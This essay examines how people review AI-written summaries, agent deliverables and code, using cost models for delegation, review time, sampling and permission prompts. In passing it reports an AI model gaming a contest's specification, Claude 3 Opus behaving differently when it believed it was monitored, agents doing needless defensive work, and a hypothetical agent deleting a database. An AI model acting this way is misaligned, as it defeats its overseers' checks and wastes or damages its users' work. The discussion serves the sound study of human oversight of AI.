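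A bigger weakness is that the template opens with a statement that the summary accurately represents the work, and every box is already ticked. An author could paste it in without reading the draft, much as Bainbridge's operators could fill in a log without noticing the numbers. Readers would then trust the summary more than if it had no checklist. Blank fields would be harder to fake. To fill in "Number of participants analysed: ___, page ___", the author has to open the paper, or at least write down something that a reader can prove wrong.

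Veletsianos argues that a few minutes of checking is little time compared with what it takes to correct a misleading summary that has spread. Williams-Hoffman's weeks of correspondence with Elsevier support the claim that correction is slow. But checking is worthwhile only if the checklist catches errors, and a trial with planted errors could settle that fairly easily.

### A second AI as checker

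In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 published AI papers. It looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations, and tables that contradict the text, and ignored novelty, writing quality and choices of experimental design. One pass of the model listed possible mistakes, and another tried to remove the false alarms.

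The researchers examined 316 flagged mistakes in 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. To measure recall, the share of errors the checker catches, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60.0% of them, and 55.9% of those in ordinary text. That is about twice the share that the *BMJ*'s reviewers caught, but the comparison is very rough because the errors were of different kinds. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and its successors probably do better.

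The checker proposed fixes for 207 of the 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of those fixes were correct. That is 75.8% of the proposed fixes but only 65% of the mistakes, so the paper's abstract is slightly misleading when it says that the checker proposed correct fixes for 75.8% of the identified mistakes. About one proposed fix in four was wrong or inadequate, so an author who accepted them all would leave some errors in place and might add new ones.

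Running the checker costs less than 50 cents a paper, but somebody has to look into each flag, and the study didn't record how long that took. Some false alarms were easy to dismiss. In one, the software that converted the paper to text had lost a square root sign, and the checker flagged the resulting formula. Others took more thought, such as when a paper used a familiar letter for an unusual purpose.

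False alarms become a larger share of the flags as drafts improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 summaries contain 1,500 statements, of which 30 are wrong. A checker that finds 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of the correct statements will raise 18 real alarms and 29 false ones. Its precision is 38%, although it is a good checker by most standards. At three minutes per flag, the author spends 141 minutes to catch 18 errors, or about eight minutes each. That is worthwhile if an error would waste hours. The greater danger is that, after a run of false alarms, the author will start dismissing flags without checking them.

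The checker may also miss the same errors as the model that wrote the draft. If an author misses half of the errors and the AI checker misses 40%, together they miss 20%, provided their misses are unrelated. If the author catches none of the errors that the AI misses, together they still miss 40%. The problem is likely to be worst when one model both writes and checks, because a model that wrote "adults" instead of "adults aged 65 to 80" may accept the same substitution when it checks the draft.

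Using another company's model as the checker is a sensible precaution, but it may not help with overgeneralised conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee found these more often in summaries from nine of the ten models they tested than in the original abstracts. A model that overgeneralises when it writes may still recognise the fault when asked to look for it. Bianchi and colleagues' recall figure doesn't measure that ability, because people devised the planted errors and the checker judged each paper against itself rather than an AI summary against a paper.

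### When the author and the AI disagree

Authors have reason to be cautious about assuming that an AI is wrong when it contradicts them. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished physics problems from specialists, each of which would typically take a leading expert up to a day, and compared AI answers with the experts' solutions. At first they marked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems where its answer was right. The experts found the subtle errors in their own solutions only when they looked again. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

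When an expert and an AI disagree, therefore, at least one of them is wrong, and which is more likely to be wrong depends on how reliable each is. If an expert is wrong 5% of the time and the AI 2%, and their errors are unrelated, the expert is at fault in about 72% of the cases where exactly one of them is wrong. If the AI is less reliable than the expert, the AI is more likely to be at fault. GLM 5.3, an open model, solved only 21 of the same 50 problems when it had web access, so an expert who disagreed with it would usually have been right.

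Agreement between an expert and an AI is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the investigators had no reason to recheck matching answers and could have missed errors that both made.

An author usually knows their own sample size, and knows it better than most experts know the answer to a new calculation. But the author may remember the number of people enrolled instead of the smaller number analyzed, or the paper itself may contain a mistake. One reader in the medical-notes experiment found an error in the source note while following the links. So when a checker flags a number, the author should check the table or the data instead of relying on memory.

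### Changing the order of work

An author can also list the paper's key points before seeing the draft. MIDAS's *Checking AI Output*, a guide for researchers, recommends writing down your own position first to compare with the AI's version. This is advice, not a tested result, but it makes sense for catching omissions. An author whose list includes "self-reported falls" can see that the draft leaves them out, without having to remember the point while reading fluent prose.

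The experiment with heartbeat recordings provides some evidence against listing the facts of your study before reading the AI's summary. People who formed an opinion before seeing the AI's advice accepted more wrong advice than those who saw the advice first. But they were choosing between two answers on an unfamiliar task, and an author who knows the study has less reason to defer to the AI.

In a preregistered experiment (one whose plans are recorded in advance), Lee, Yin, Jia and colleagues (2026) had 269 professionals write a text without AI, copy and paste an AI's text, or draft something themselves and then refine it with AI. Everyone then did another writing task without AI. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* reports that those who pasted felt nearly 20% less ownership of the text than those who wrote unaided, and nearly 10%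 less confidence in their own abilities. They enjoyed the first task more, but were less satisfied with their work when they went back to writing alone. Those who drafted first felt much the same as those who wrote without AI.

The experiment measured feelings, and Penn State reports nothing about errors or checking time. People who feel that a text is theirs might check it more carefully, because their reputation depends on it, or they might equally check it less carefully, as people do with their own familiar sentences.

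Fourie argues in *Writing Is Not Thinking* that someone who lets AI be the first to put a problem into words may end up with "a better text and a weaker judge". This is less of a worry for summaries of finished papers, since the author has already done that thinking, unless AI wrote the paper too.

The author can go further and write the whole summary, then have the AI edit it. Gravel's researchers did roughly this, and GPT-4 dropped confidence intervals and other information from their abstracts. If the software had shown deletions as crossed-out text and marked every other change, the researchers would have had to check only the changes, and could have spotted omissions as easily as fabrications. This method loses most of the time savings because the author still does the writing. It best suits people who know what they want to say but are slow to phrase it in English. Fourie also expects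 researchers writing in a second language to gain the most from AI drafting.

An easier change is to label the text an early draft. In Atlassian's experiment, polished text drew less criticism, but adding this label and a request for feedback restored most of the lost criticism.

### A procedure for checking a 250-word summary

The following procedure combines the aids best supported by evidence or reasoning. It is untested as a whole, and the times are guesses for an author who knows the paper and has it open. The author can check every sentence of a summary this short, so sampling is unnecessary.

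1. **List the key points before opening the draft (3 minutes).** Write down who was studied and how many, the main result and its size, what kind of study it was, and the two limitations most likely to change a reader's mind. Look up anything you aren't sure of.
2. **Check the numbers (6 minutes).** Find each number in the paper's tables, not in your memory. Check what it counts, what it is a share of, and what it is compared with. At the 46 seconds per answer that strangers needed with a full article, eight numbers take about six minutes.
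3. **Check the scope and the causal wording (4 minutes).** For each conclusion, ask which people, where, and for how long. Then mark every verb such as "reduces", "improves" or "prevents", and ask whether the study's design supports it. Treat recommendations the same way.
4. **Look for missing limitations (4 minutes).** Start from the paper this time. Go through your list and the limitations section, and ask of each point whether a reader would act differently without it.
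5. **Ask a different AI model for objections (3 minutes).** Have it quote the passage of the paper behind each one. Do this last, so that its silence about a sentence doesn't discourage you from checking it. Look up each objection before changing anything, then reread the sentences you changed.

Suppose the draft of the walking study contains these sentences: "In a two-year study of 412 adults, regular walking reduced falls by a third. Older people should be encouraged to walk." In this invented example, 41 of the 412 adults dropped out, so the paper's main table covers 371 people. Of the regular walkers, 18% fell, compared with 27% of the others. "A third" is correct as a relative reduction, but it doesn't show that the absolute difference is nine percentage points.

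The scope check adds the age range of 65 to 80. The causal check removes "reduced" and the recommendation, because nobody assigned people to walk. The author's list adds two limitations: participants reported their own falls, and healthier people may walk more. A corrected version could read: "Among 371 adults aged 65 to 80, 18% of regular walkers fell within two years, compared with 27% of others. Participants reported their own falls, and healthier people may walk more, so the study cannot show that walking prevents falls."

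The correction adds 19 words, so other text has to be cut to keep the summary within 250 words. The author should make that cut, because an AI told to shorten the text may remove the limitations again.

The five steps take 20 minutes and getting the draft takes another two, not counting any repairs. An author who needs an hour to write a summary would save more than half an hour on a draft with few errors, but one who can write it in 25 minutes would save almost nothing.

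## When does it pay to have an AI agent do a task and an expert review it?

Reviewing a finished report, spreadsheet or program from an AI agent is harder than checking a 250-word summary. The expert usually hasn't watched the agent work, and a wrong total may come from a bad assumption that isn't stated in the report. If the work isn't good enough, the expert may have to do the whole task after already spending time on the review.

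### How often must the agent succeed?

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) calculated in *GDPval* how these failures affect the time saved. The OpenAI team collected 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations from professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from AI systems and a professional.

In the study's simplest scenario, an expert lets the AI try once, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

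M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the AI's time, R is the review time, H is the time the expert would take alone, and w is the share of outputs that are good enough. Over the 220 tasks, R averaged 109 minutes and H averaged 404. GPT-5 took less than five minutes, so M hardly matters.

With M at zero, delegation saves time when w exceeds R/H, which is 109/404 here, or about 27%. If half of the outputs are acceptable, the expected time is 311 minutes and the expert works 1.3 times as fast as alone. If 80% are acceptable, the expected time is 190 minutes and the expert works 2.1 times as fast. Even if every output were acceptable, the expert would work only 3.7 times as fast, because reviewing each one would still take 109 minutes.

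GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times as fast as the experts, but experts preferred it to the professional's version only 39% of the time. When the time spent reviewing and redoing work is included, the speed-up falls to 1.12 times. Experts preferred the older GPT-4o's work 12.5% of the time, and using that model would have made experts slower.

But work can be good enough without beating a professional's. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-examine GPT-5 outputs that had lost. The experts rated about 29% of them unfit for use, including roughly 3% that were harmful or dangerously wrong. They most often judged the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. If those shares hold for everything that didn't win, about 82% of GPT-5's outputs were usable, and the speed-up rises from 1.12 to about 2.2. Whether delegating is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on whether the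 client wants the best version or just a usable one.

The times are uncertain too. The experts who supplied the tasks estimated H, and other experts checked the estimates. The same paper elsewhere gives an average of 9.5 hours for these 220 tasks, which would lower the threshold from 27% to 19%. The review times come from graders who had to read an unfamiliar task but could compare the AI's work with a professional's. A reviewer in an office often set the task and knows the background, but has no second version to help spot omissions.

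When a text is short, checking it takes up a larger share of the time an AI draft could save. If a bad draft is worth nothing, an author who needs 20 minutes to check an abstract and 60 to write one breaks even when a third of the drafts are usable. An author who can write it in 25 minutes breaks even only when four out of five are usable.

The assumption that the expert starts from scratch is pessimistic, since an expert can often repair bad work or ask the AI to try again. If the expert keeps asking until an output is acceptable, the expected time is (M + R)/w, and GPT-5's speed-up rises to 1.39. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Patwardhan and colleagues think later attempts would do better, because the expert can correct the instructions. But some tasks are beyond a given model, and the expert then wastes another 109 minutes reviewing each further attempt.

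Today's models are much better than GPT-5, but their success rate still varies widely with the kind of work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results on freelance projects such as architecture, animation and web apps. Human judges rated Claude Fable 5's work at least as good as a professional's on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark was released. At that rate, delegation saves time only if reviewing a project takes less than 15.8% of the time it takes to do it. That may be true of an animation, which a client can judge by watching it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

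GDPval's tasks also came with complete instructions. With the instructions cut to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse, largely because it struggled to work out the missing context. The formula leaves out the time it takes to write complete instructions. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which uses the same 220 tasks, has a better measure. Its figure for an expert working with AI covers setup, prompting, monitoring, review and correction, including time spent waiting.

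### What if the reviewer is sometimes wrong?

The formula assumes that the reviewer accepts all the good work and rejects all the bad, but GDPval's experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. When they re-rated the GPT-5 work that had lost to a professional's, 23% of their ratings favored GPT-5. Some of this disagreement is taste, but reviewers also miss real errors. The physicians in Biro's study missed two thirds of the serious errors in the drafts they reviewed.

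To allow for this, let a be the share of outputs that really are acceptable, s the share of those that the reviewer accepts, and d the share of unacceptable outputs that the reviewer rejects. Then

Expected time: M + R + [a(1 − s) + (1 − a)d]H

Chance of letting through unacceptable work: (1 − a)(1 − d)

The table uses GDPval's average times and assumes that half of the outputs are acceptable. The reviewers are invented.

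| Reviewer | Bad outputs rejected | Good outputs accepted | Expected minutes | Speed-up | Bad outputs let through per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% | 100% | 311 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Usually right | 80% | 90% | 291 | 1.4 | 10 |
| Too strict | 95% | 60% | 382 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Misses two thirds of failures | 33% | 100% | 176 | 2.3 | 33 |

The reviewer who misses most of the failures appears to gain the most from AI. A company that looked only at its records would see this reviewer accept 83% of the agent's work and finish more than twice as fast as an expert working alone. It might well conclude that the agent is excellent, even though half of the agent's work is unacceptable. An acceptance rate is therefore a poor estimate of w unless someone has separately tested how accurately the reviewers judge the work.

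When the reviewer misses a failure, nobody spends the 404 minutes it would have taken to redo the task. This is a net saving only if the faulty work does less than 404 minutes' worth of harm, in which case the task was hardly worth redoing. The strict reviewer rejects good work, and redoing it uses up nearly all of the time that the agent saved.

Rare disasters can outweigh a small average saving. By GDPval's strict standard, GPT-5 saves about 44 minutes per task. If 3% of the outputs that didn't win were harmful or dangerously wrong, they would make up nearly 2% of all outputs. A reviewer who missed one in three of these would let one through in about 160 tasks. The saving would disappear if each one caused losses worth more than about 120 hours of work. A wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud, two of the study's examples, could easily do so. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge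 that their analysis leaves out the cost of such mistakes. It also leaves out the mistakes that experts make when they work alone, and the general break-even condition needs both.

### Developers who were slower but felt faster

GDPval's speed-ups are calculated, and nobody in the study delegated a task and timed the whole process. METR did time this, in the trial with software developers that Lijo cited, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in large open-source projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, so they were checking AI code that had to fit software they knew very well.

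Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, though the margin of error runs from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%. Another developer normally reviewed the finished code under the project's usual process. After that review, developers spent an average of another 15 minutes on each task when they could use AI and nine when they couldn't, a difference that could be chance. So AI probably didn't make the code much better or worse, but the trial did not count the errors that developers caught or missed.

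Screen recordings showed that when the developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that is about 11 minutes. This accounts for only part of the extra 19 minutes, and AI also reduced the time spent writing code and looking things up. The rest of the added time went to prompting, waiting and doing nothing visible on screen.

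The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three quarters said they read every line of AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. One spent at least an hour on an AI solution before deleting it and writing the code without help. An acceptance rate of 44% would be well above GDPval's threshold of 27%, but a suggestion is only part of a task, and someone who knows the code can often write that part quickly. The slowdown seemed larger on the tasks the developers knew best, and it is probably also larger for authors who know their paper well.

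The 19% slowdown is out of date because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind current models. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that newer models already needed much less guidance, and that anyone citing the result three months later would be making a mistake. The participant had also kept some tasks out of the trial because they seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI, so the trial may have missed some of the tasks where AI helped most.

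METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks with AI now took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both results are compatible with no change (METR, 2026). Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. This probably hides some of the time AI saves, so the team thinks the true speed-up is larger.

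Agents also make time hard to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and then couldn't say how long the first task had taken.

In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the earlier developers had been. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program for training a model. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This is good evidence that better models save people time, but it doesn't show how long the task would take without AI.

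Delegating can also make the next review harder. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) finds that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding. A developer who understands a project less well will presumably have more trouble spotting an agent's mistakes.

### Two papers judged by people who had done the research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the agent experiment closest to having researchers check AI accounts of their own work. The team took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, including a one-day extension, and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus money for experiments. It had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, which the original researchers then reviewed. They had spent months on the same question, though they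 weren't checking a summary of their own work.

One question was whether changing a language model's weights can separate and control its personality traits. For the other, the agent had to design an alarm that goes off when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, becomes less accurate on new data.

The authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personality 2 out of 6 and the one on TabPFN 1 out of 6. They filled in a conference review form with a summary, strengths and weaknesses, questions for the writer, and scores for quality, clarity, significance and originality. Kirgis and colleagues say such reviews take days, though they don't give exact times. This is one reason they studied only two papers.

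The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The agent's error is a more serious version of the overgeneralisation Peters and Chin-Yee found in AI summaries. Nguyen also knew from experience that the signals don't work, recognised the agent's alternative method from earlier papers, and noticed that the main text and an appendix described it differently. An outsider could have spotted the contradiction, but would probably have needed much longer to recognise the method.

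David Africa, who reviewed the other paper, objected that its main measurement might be circular. The agent trained a model on text typical of a trait, then measured the trait by counting words from a list associated with it. Africa also found the writing so dense and full of caveats that it was hard to tell what the agent had done, even though the team had already asked both agents to rewrite their papers more accessibly. A badly written paper takes more work to review, even when every statement in it is true.

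The authors knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems and disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon achieve runaway self-improvement. But the specific criticisms are hard to attribute to prejudice, and the AI reviewers that the agents consulted raised many of the same ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research.

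Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents succeed. An agent that produces an acceptable paper one time in five would still fail twice in a row 64% of the time. By GDPval's formula, that success rate could be more than enough for delegation to save time. If the research takes 60 working days and the review takes three, delegation saves time when more than 5% of the papers are acceptable, ignoring the cost of running the agent.

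The formula overstates the benefit of delegating here, though. The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had already answered the question themselves, so they had spent H before the review began. A researcher who delegates to avoid months of work won't have that knowledge, and will either review more slowly or miss more. The experiment differs in this way from delegating whole projects to agents, which Kirgis and colleagues argue it closely matches. A quick review by strangers is a poor substitute for a review by someone who has done the work. Kirgis and colleagues note that the NeurIPS experiment with two committees implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected in a rerun.

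AI reviewers could save the expert time by rejecting bad papers first. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, which was right both times, but it might reject good papers too. Another AI tool recommended accepting early drafts.

The agents handled all of the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and each paper contained minor findings that interested the authors. A second run on the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some of them.

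### When a computer does the checking

Review takes far less of an expert's time if a computer can do it. Software developers write tests, which run a program and compare its results with the expected ones. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer then checks that every step follows. Failed attempts take almost none of the expert's time, so even an agent that succeeds once in 100 tries can be useful. Models have also been improving quickly at such work. METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results.

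The expert still has to make sure that the computer is checking the right thing. This matters more when the agent makes many attempts, because each additional attempt is another chance for a flaw in the check to let a wrong answer pass. In a made-up example, if 1% of attempts are correct and another 0.5% are wrong but pass, a third of the passing attempts are wrong. If 90% were correct and the same 0.5% were wrong but passed, fewer than one in 150 passing attempts would be wrong.

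An agent may also find such flaws by looking for easier ways to pass. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible. Claude Fable 5 did best at both the task and specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. A person has to decide whether the method was fair, because a clock can measure only how fast the training ran.

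Tests also cover only what someone thought to test, so code can pass them all and still be a nuisance to maintain. Becker and colleagues reported in 2025 that agents could often write code that did its main job but left out documentation and important tests, or broke the project's style rules. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) studies agents that do unnecessary defensive work, such as guarding against problems that can't occur. In that study, developers with at least five years' experience reviewed runs that had already passed the checks and decided whether they would use the result.

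If the agent also writes the tests, the same misunderstanding can appear in both the analysis and the tests. In the invented walking study, 412 adults enrolled and the main analysis covered the 371 who stayed. An agent might analyse all 412 and write a test that confirms the groups add up to 412. The test would pass, and only someone who knew about the 41 dropouts would notice that it checked for the wrong number. The reviewer should therefore compare the tests with the original request before relying on them.

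For a computer-checked proof, nobody has to recheck the steps, but someone has to read the theorem and its definitions. Formal languages have some surprising conventions. In Lean, for example, 3 - 5 equals 0 for natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may change meaning. The assumptions may also contradict each other, in which case the computer will accept a proof of any conclusion. Finding one example that satisfies all the assumptions rules this out. Reading the statement may take an hour while the proof runs to thousands of lines, so the expert still saves a great deal of work.

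Research papers usually mix claims that a computer can check with claims it can't. Kirgis and colleagues' agents supplied code to reproduce their results. Running the code could confirm that the signals the TabPFN agent tried had failed, but it couldn't confirm the claim Nguyen rejected, which was that every other signal would fail too.

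## How should limited human review be spread over the work of many agents?

When no computer can do the checking, a company that runs more agents needs more hours from people who can judge their work. The company can double the number of agents by buying more computing power, but finding and training twice as many reviewers takes far longer.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor. A researcher who did nothing but review would therefore have about 2.6 hours to check each agent-day. Researchers also have to steer the agents. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

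As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic was adding to its software. *When AI builds itself*, a report by the company, says that the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. If engineers still spent as much time reviewing as they did in 2024, code that got an hour of review then would now get seven and a half minutes. Anthropic warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. It expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

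Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. AI is automating some parts of the work, but people remain involved. They could be steering an agent without checking its output, so we can't tell from this how much of the work anyone reviewed.

### Longer queues and silent approvals

Developers normally propose a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before merging it into the project. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold, and AI came to write about 90% of them, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Reviewers may have read some of those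 carefully before approving them. The company eventually kept up by sending many changes through AI review and automatic approval, not by getting people to review faster.

Reviewers also seem to put off reviewing AI's work. *8 million pull requests reveal where engineering productivity breaks down* (Pearson, 2026) reports that AI-generated pull requests waited more than 16 hours for a reviewer, compared with about 3.3 hours for those written without AI. Once started, reviews of AI-generated requests took 194 minutes, compared with 252 for the others. Pearson suspects that the faster reviews were superficial. That is plausible, but the data don't show it, and Pearson works for LinearB, which sells tools for managing code review. 32.7% of the AI-generated requests were merged within 30 days, compared with 84.5% of the others. If people review every request, they review about three AI-generated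 ones for each one they merge.

Other data point to longer reviews. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, whose median review became more than five times as long as their teams went from low to high AI use. As with the hospital logs, neither company's durations measure time spent reading.

In public projects, by contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests take less time to merge on average than people's. This may be because most of them skip human review, rather than because the projects have reviewers to spare. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) finds no recorded human participation in the review of 84% of about 33,600 agent-written pull requests, although a maintainer may read a change without leaving a trace.

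### How long should a reviewer spend on one item?

The break-even condition treated the catch rate as fixed, but a reviewer can usually catch more errors by checking for longer. Suppose that C minutes of checking catch a share

d = 1 − e^(−kC)

of the errors. The number k measures how quickly the reviewer finds them. At k = 0.1, each minute catches roughly a tenth of the errors that remain, so seven minutes catch half and 25 minutes catch about 92%.

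As before, G is the time it takes to obtain the work, q the chance that it contains an error, F the repair cost and L the loss from a residual error. The expected cost of the AI route becomes

G + C + qF + q(L − F)·e^(−kC)

Another minute of checking costs one minute and saves about qk(L − F)·e^(−kC) minutes of expected loss. The reviewer should stop when the saving has fallen to one minute, which happens at

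C = (1/k)·ln(qk(L − F))

If qk(L − F) is less than 1, even the first minute of review isn't worthwhile. The table uses k = 0.1 and L − F = 400 minutes.

| Chance of error (q) | Best checking time | Errors caught | Residual error rate | Checking time plus q(L − F)·e^(−kC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25 minutes | 92% | 2.5% | 35 minutes |
| 10% | 14 minutes | 75% | 2.5% | 24 minutes |
| 3% | 2 minutes | 17% | 2.5% | 12 minutes |
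| 1% | none | 0% | 1% | 4 minutes |

A model that makes errors in 3% of items instead of 30% saves the reviewer 23 minutes per item, but the finished work is no safer, because the reviewer stops in both cases when the remaining chance of error is 1/(k(L − F)), or 2.5%. The finished work becomes safer only when the model's own error rate falls below 2.5%, at which point the reviewer no longer checks it.

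The total number of errors can even rise. A reviewer who spends 25 minutes per item can check 100 items in about 41 hours and will let through two or three errors. With the better model, the reviewer can check about 1,360 items in the same time and will let through 34 errors. The company may still be better off, because it has over 13 times as much finished work, but its customers encounter more mistakes in total.

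If a better checking tool, such as one that links to the source, doubles k to 0.2, the residual error rate halves to 1.25%. The best checking time falls from 25 minutes to 16 for the 30% model but rises from two minutes to four for the 3% model, because the tool makes checking that model's work more worthwhile.

The formula's most important assumption is that the reviewer knows q. A reviewer who believes the error rate is 3% when it is 30% will check for two minutes and leave errors in 25% of the items. Reviewers can easily make this mistake, as people did in the heartbeat experiment when they trusted an AI advertised as 96% accurate.

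The formula also assumes that reviewers would find any error given enough time. If they can never see one error in five, perhaps because they don't know a fact that is missing, the best check of the 30% model leaves errors in 8.5% of items. For the 3% model, it is then best not to check at all, which leaves errors in 3% of items, so the better model does make the work safer.

The formula also ignores false alarms and the time it takes to open an item and recall its context. For the 3% model, the two-minute check saves only about ten seconds on average, so a reviewer who needs a minute to get started would do better to skip it. And k is unlikely to stay constant over a long day of mostly correct work, given the effects of rarity and time on task.

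### When there isn't time for everything

The formula assumes that the reviewer has time for every worthwhile check. If agents produce more than reviewers can check, time spent on one item is taken from another, so reviewers should spend their time where it prevents the most loss.

Suppose three items each have a 10% chance of error, and the reviewer has 23 minutes in total. Missing an error instead of repairing it would lose an extra 100 minutes on the first item, 400 on the second and 4,000 on the third.

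| Extra cost of a missed error | Equal split: checking time | Equal split: expected loss | Best split: checking time | Best split: expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 5 minutes | none | 10 minutes |
| 400 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 19 minutes | none | 40 minutes |
| 4,000 minutes | 7.7 minutes | 186 minutes | 23 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Total | 23 minutes | 209 minutes | 23 minutes | 90 minutes |

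Giving each item equal attention more than doubles the expected loss compared with the best split. Even at the best split, one more minute of review would prevent about four minutes of loss, so a company in this position should find more reviewers or run fewer agents.

Some software projects already seem to choose which changes to review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looks at public projects that merge some changes without review. These projects skipped review for 69% of agents' test changes, 41% of their code reorganizations and 25% of their bug fixes. For changes written by people, the rates ranged only from 8% to 14%. The study infers that projects choose by perceived risk. However, unreviewed tests are riskier than they look, because a faulty test can let later mistakes through.

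Individuals make similar choices. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai lets Claude Code, the company's coding agent, work without asking for approval, often in three or four sessions at once. But when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request for Kai, Kai checks each action, because an error would affect another team and would be harder to undo than one in Kai's own files.

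### Checking a sample

Reviewers can estimate q by checking a random sample. If they check 300 items and find no errors, they can say with about 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%, because at a rate of 1% the chance of 300 clean items in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%.

That calculation assumes that the reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, finding no errors in 300 items means the error rate is below about 2%. If they catch a third, as the physicians who reviewed faulty drafts did, it is below about 3%. Someone therefore has to measure the catch rate first, for example by planting errors.

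Sampling has to continue even if the formula puts the amount of checking at zero. A company that stopped checking an agent with a 1% error rate would not find out when an update raised the rate to 10%. The company must also choose items unpredictably, and the agent shouldn't be able to tell which ones someone will check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude 3 Opus behaved differently depending on whether it believed its developers would monitor its answers.

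Sampling doesn't work well for errors that are rare and very damaging. Suppose an agent deletes a customer database once in 10,000 tasks. A sample of 300 tasks has a 3% chance of including a deletion. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 tasks without finding a deletion. At ten minutes each, that is 5,000 hours of work, or about two and a half years for one person. Even then, the rate could be just under one in 10,000, and a company with many agents might run 10,000 tasks in a week.

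A sample also doesn't protect the items outside it. If an agent formats 10,000 reports badly, a sample can reveal the problem in time to fix most of them. But if an agent deletes a database, finding the deletion in a sample doesn't restore the data. Companies need to guard against actions like that beforehand, by denying the agent permission, keeping backups or requiring approval each time.

### What happens when agents ask permission?

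Requiring approval works only if people read the requests. Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that followed, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* argued that many such approvals were not meaningful reviews. Users were then approving 93% of requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

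A high approval rate, like a high share of drafts sent unedited, is weak evidence of inattention, because most requests are probably harmless. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they evidently do read some requests. A plan also gives them more to disagree with, since they may prefer another approach, whereas most commands are routine steps towards something they have already requested.

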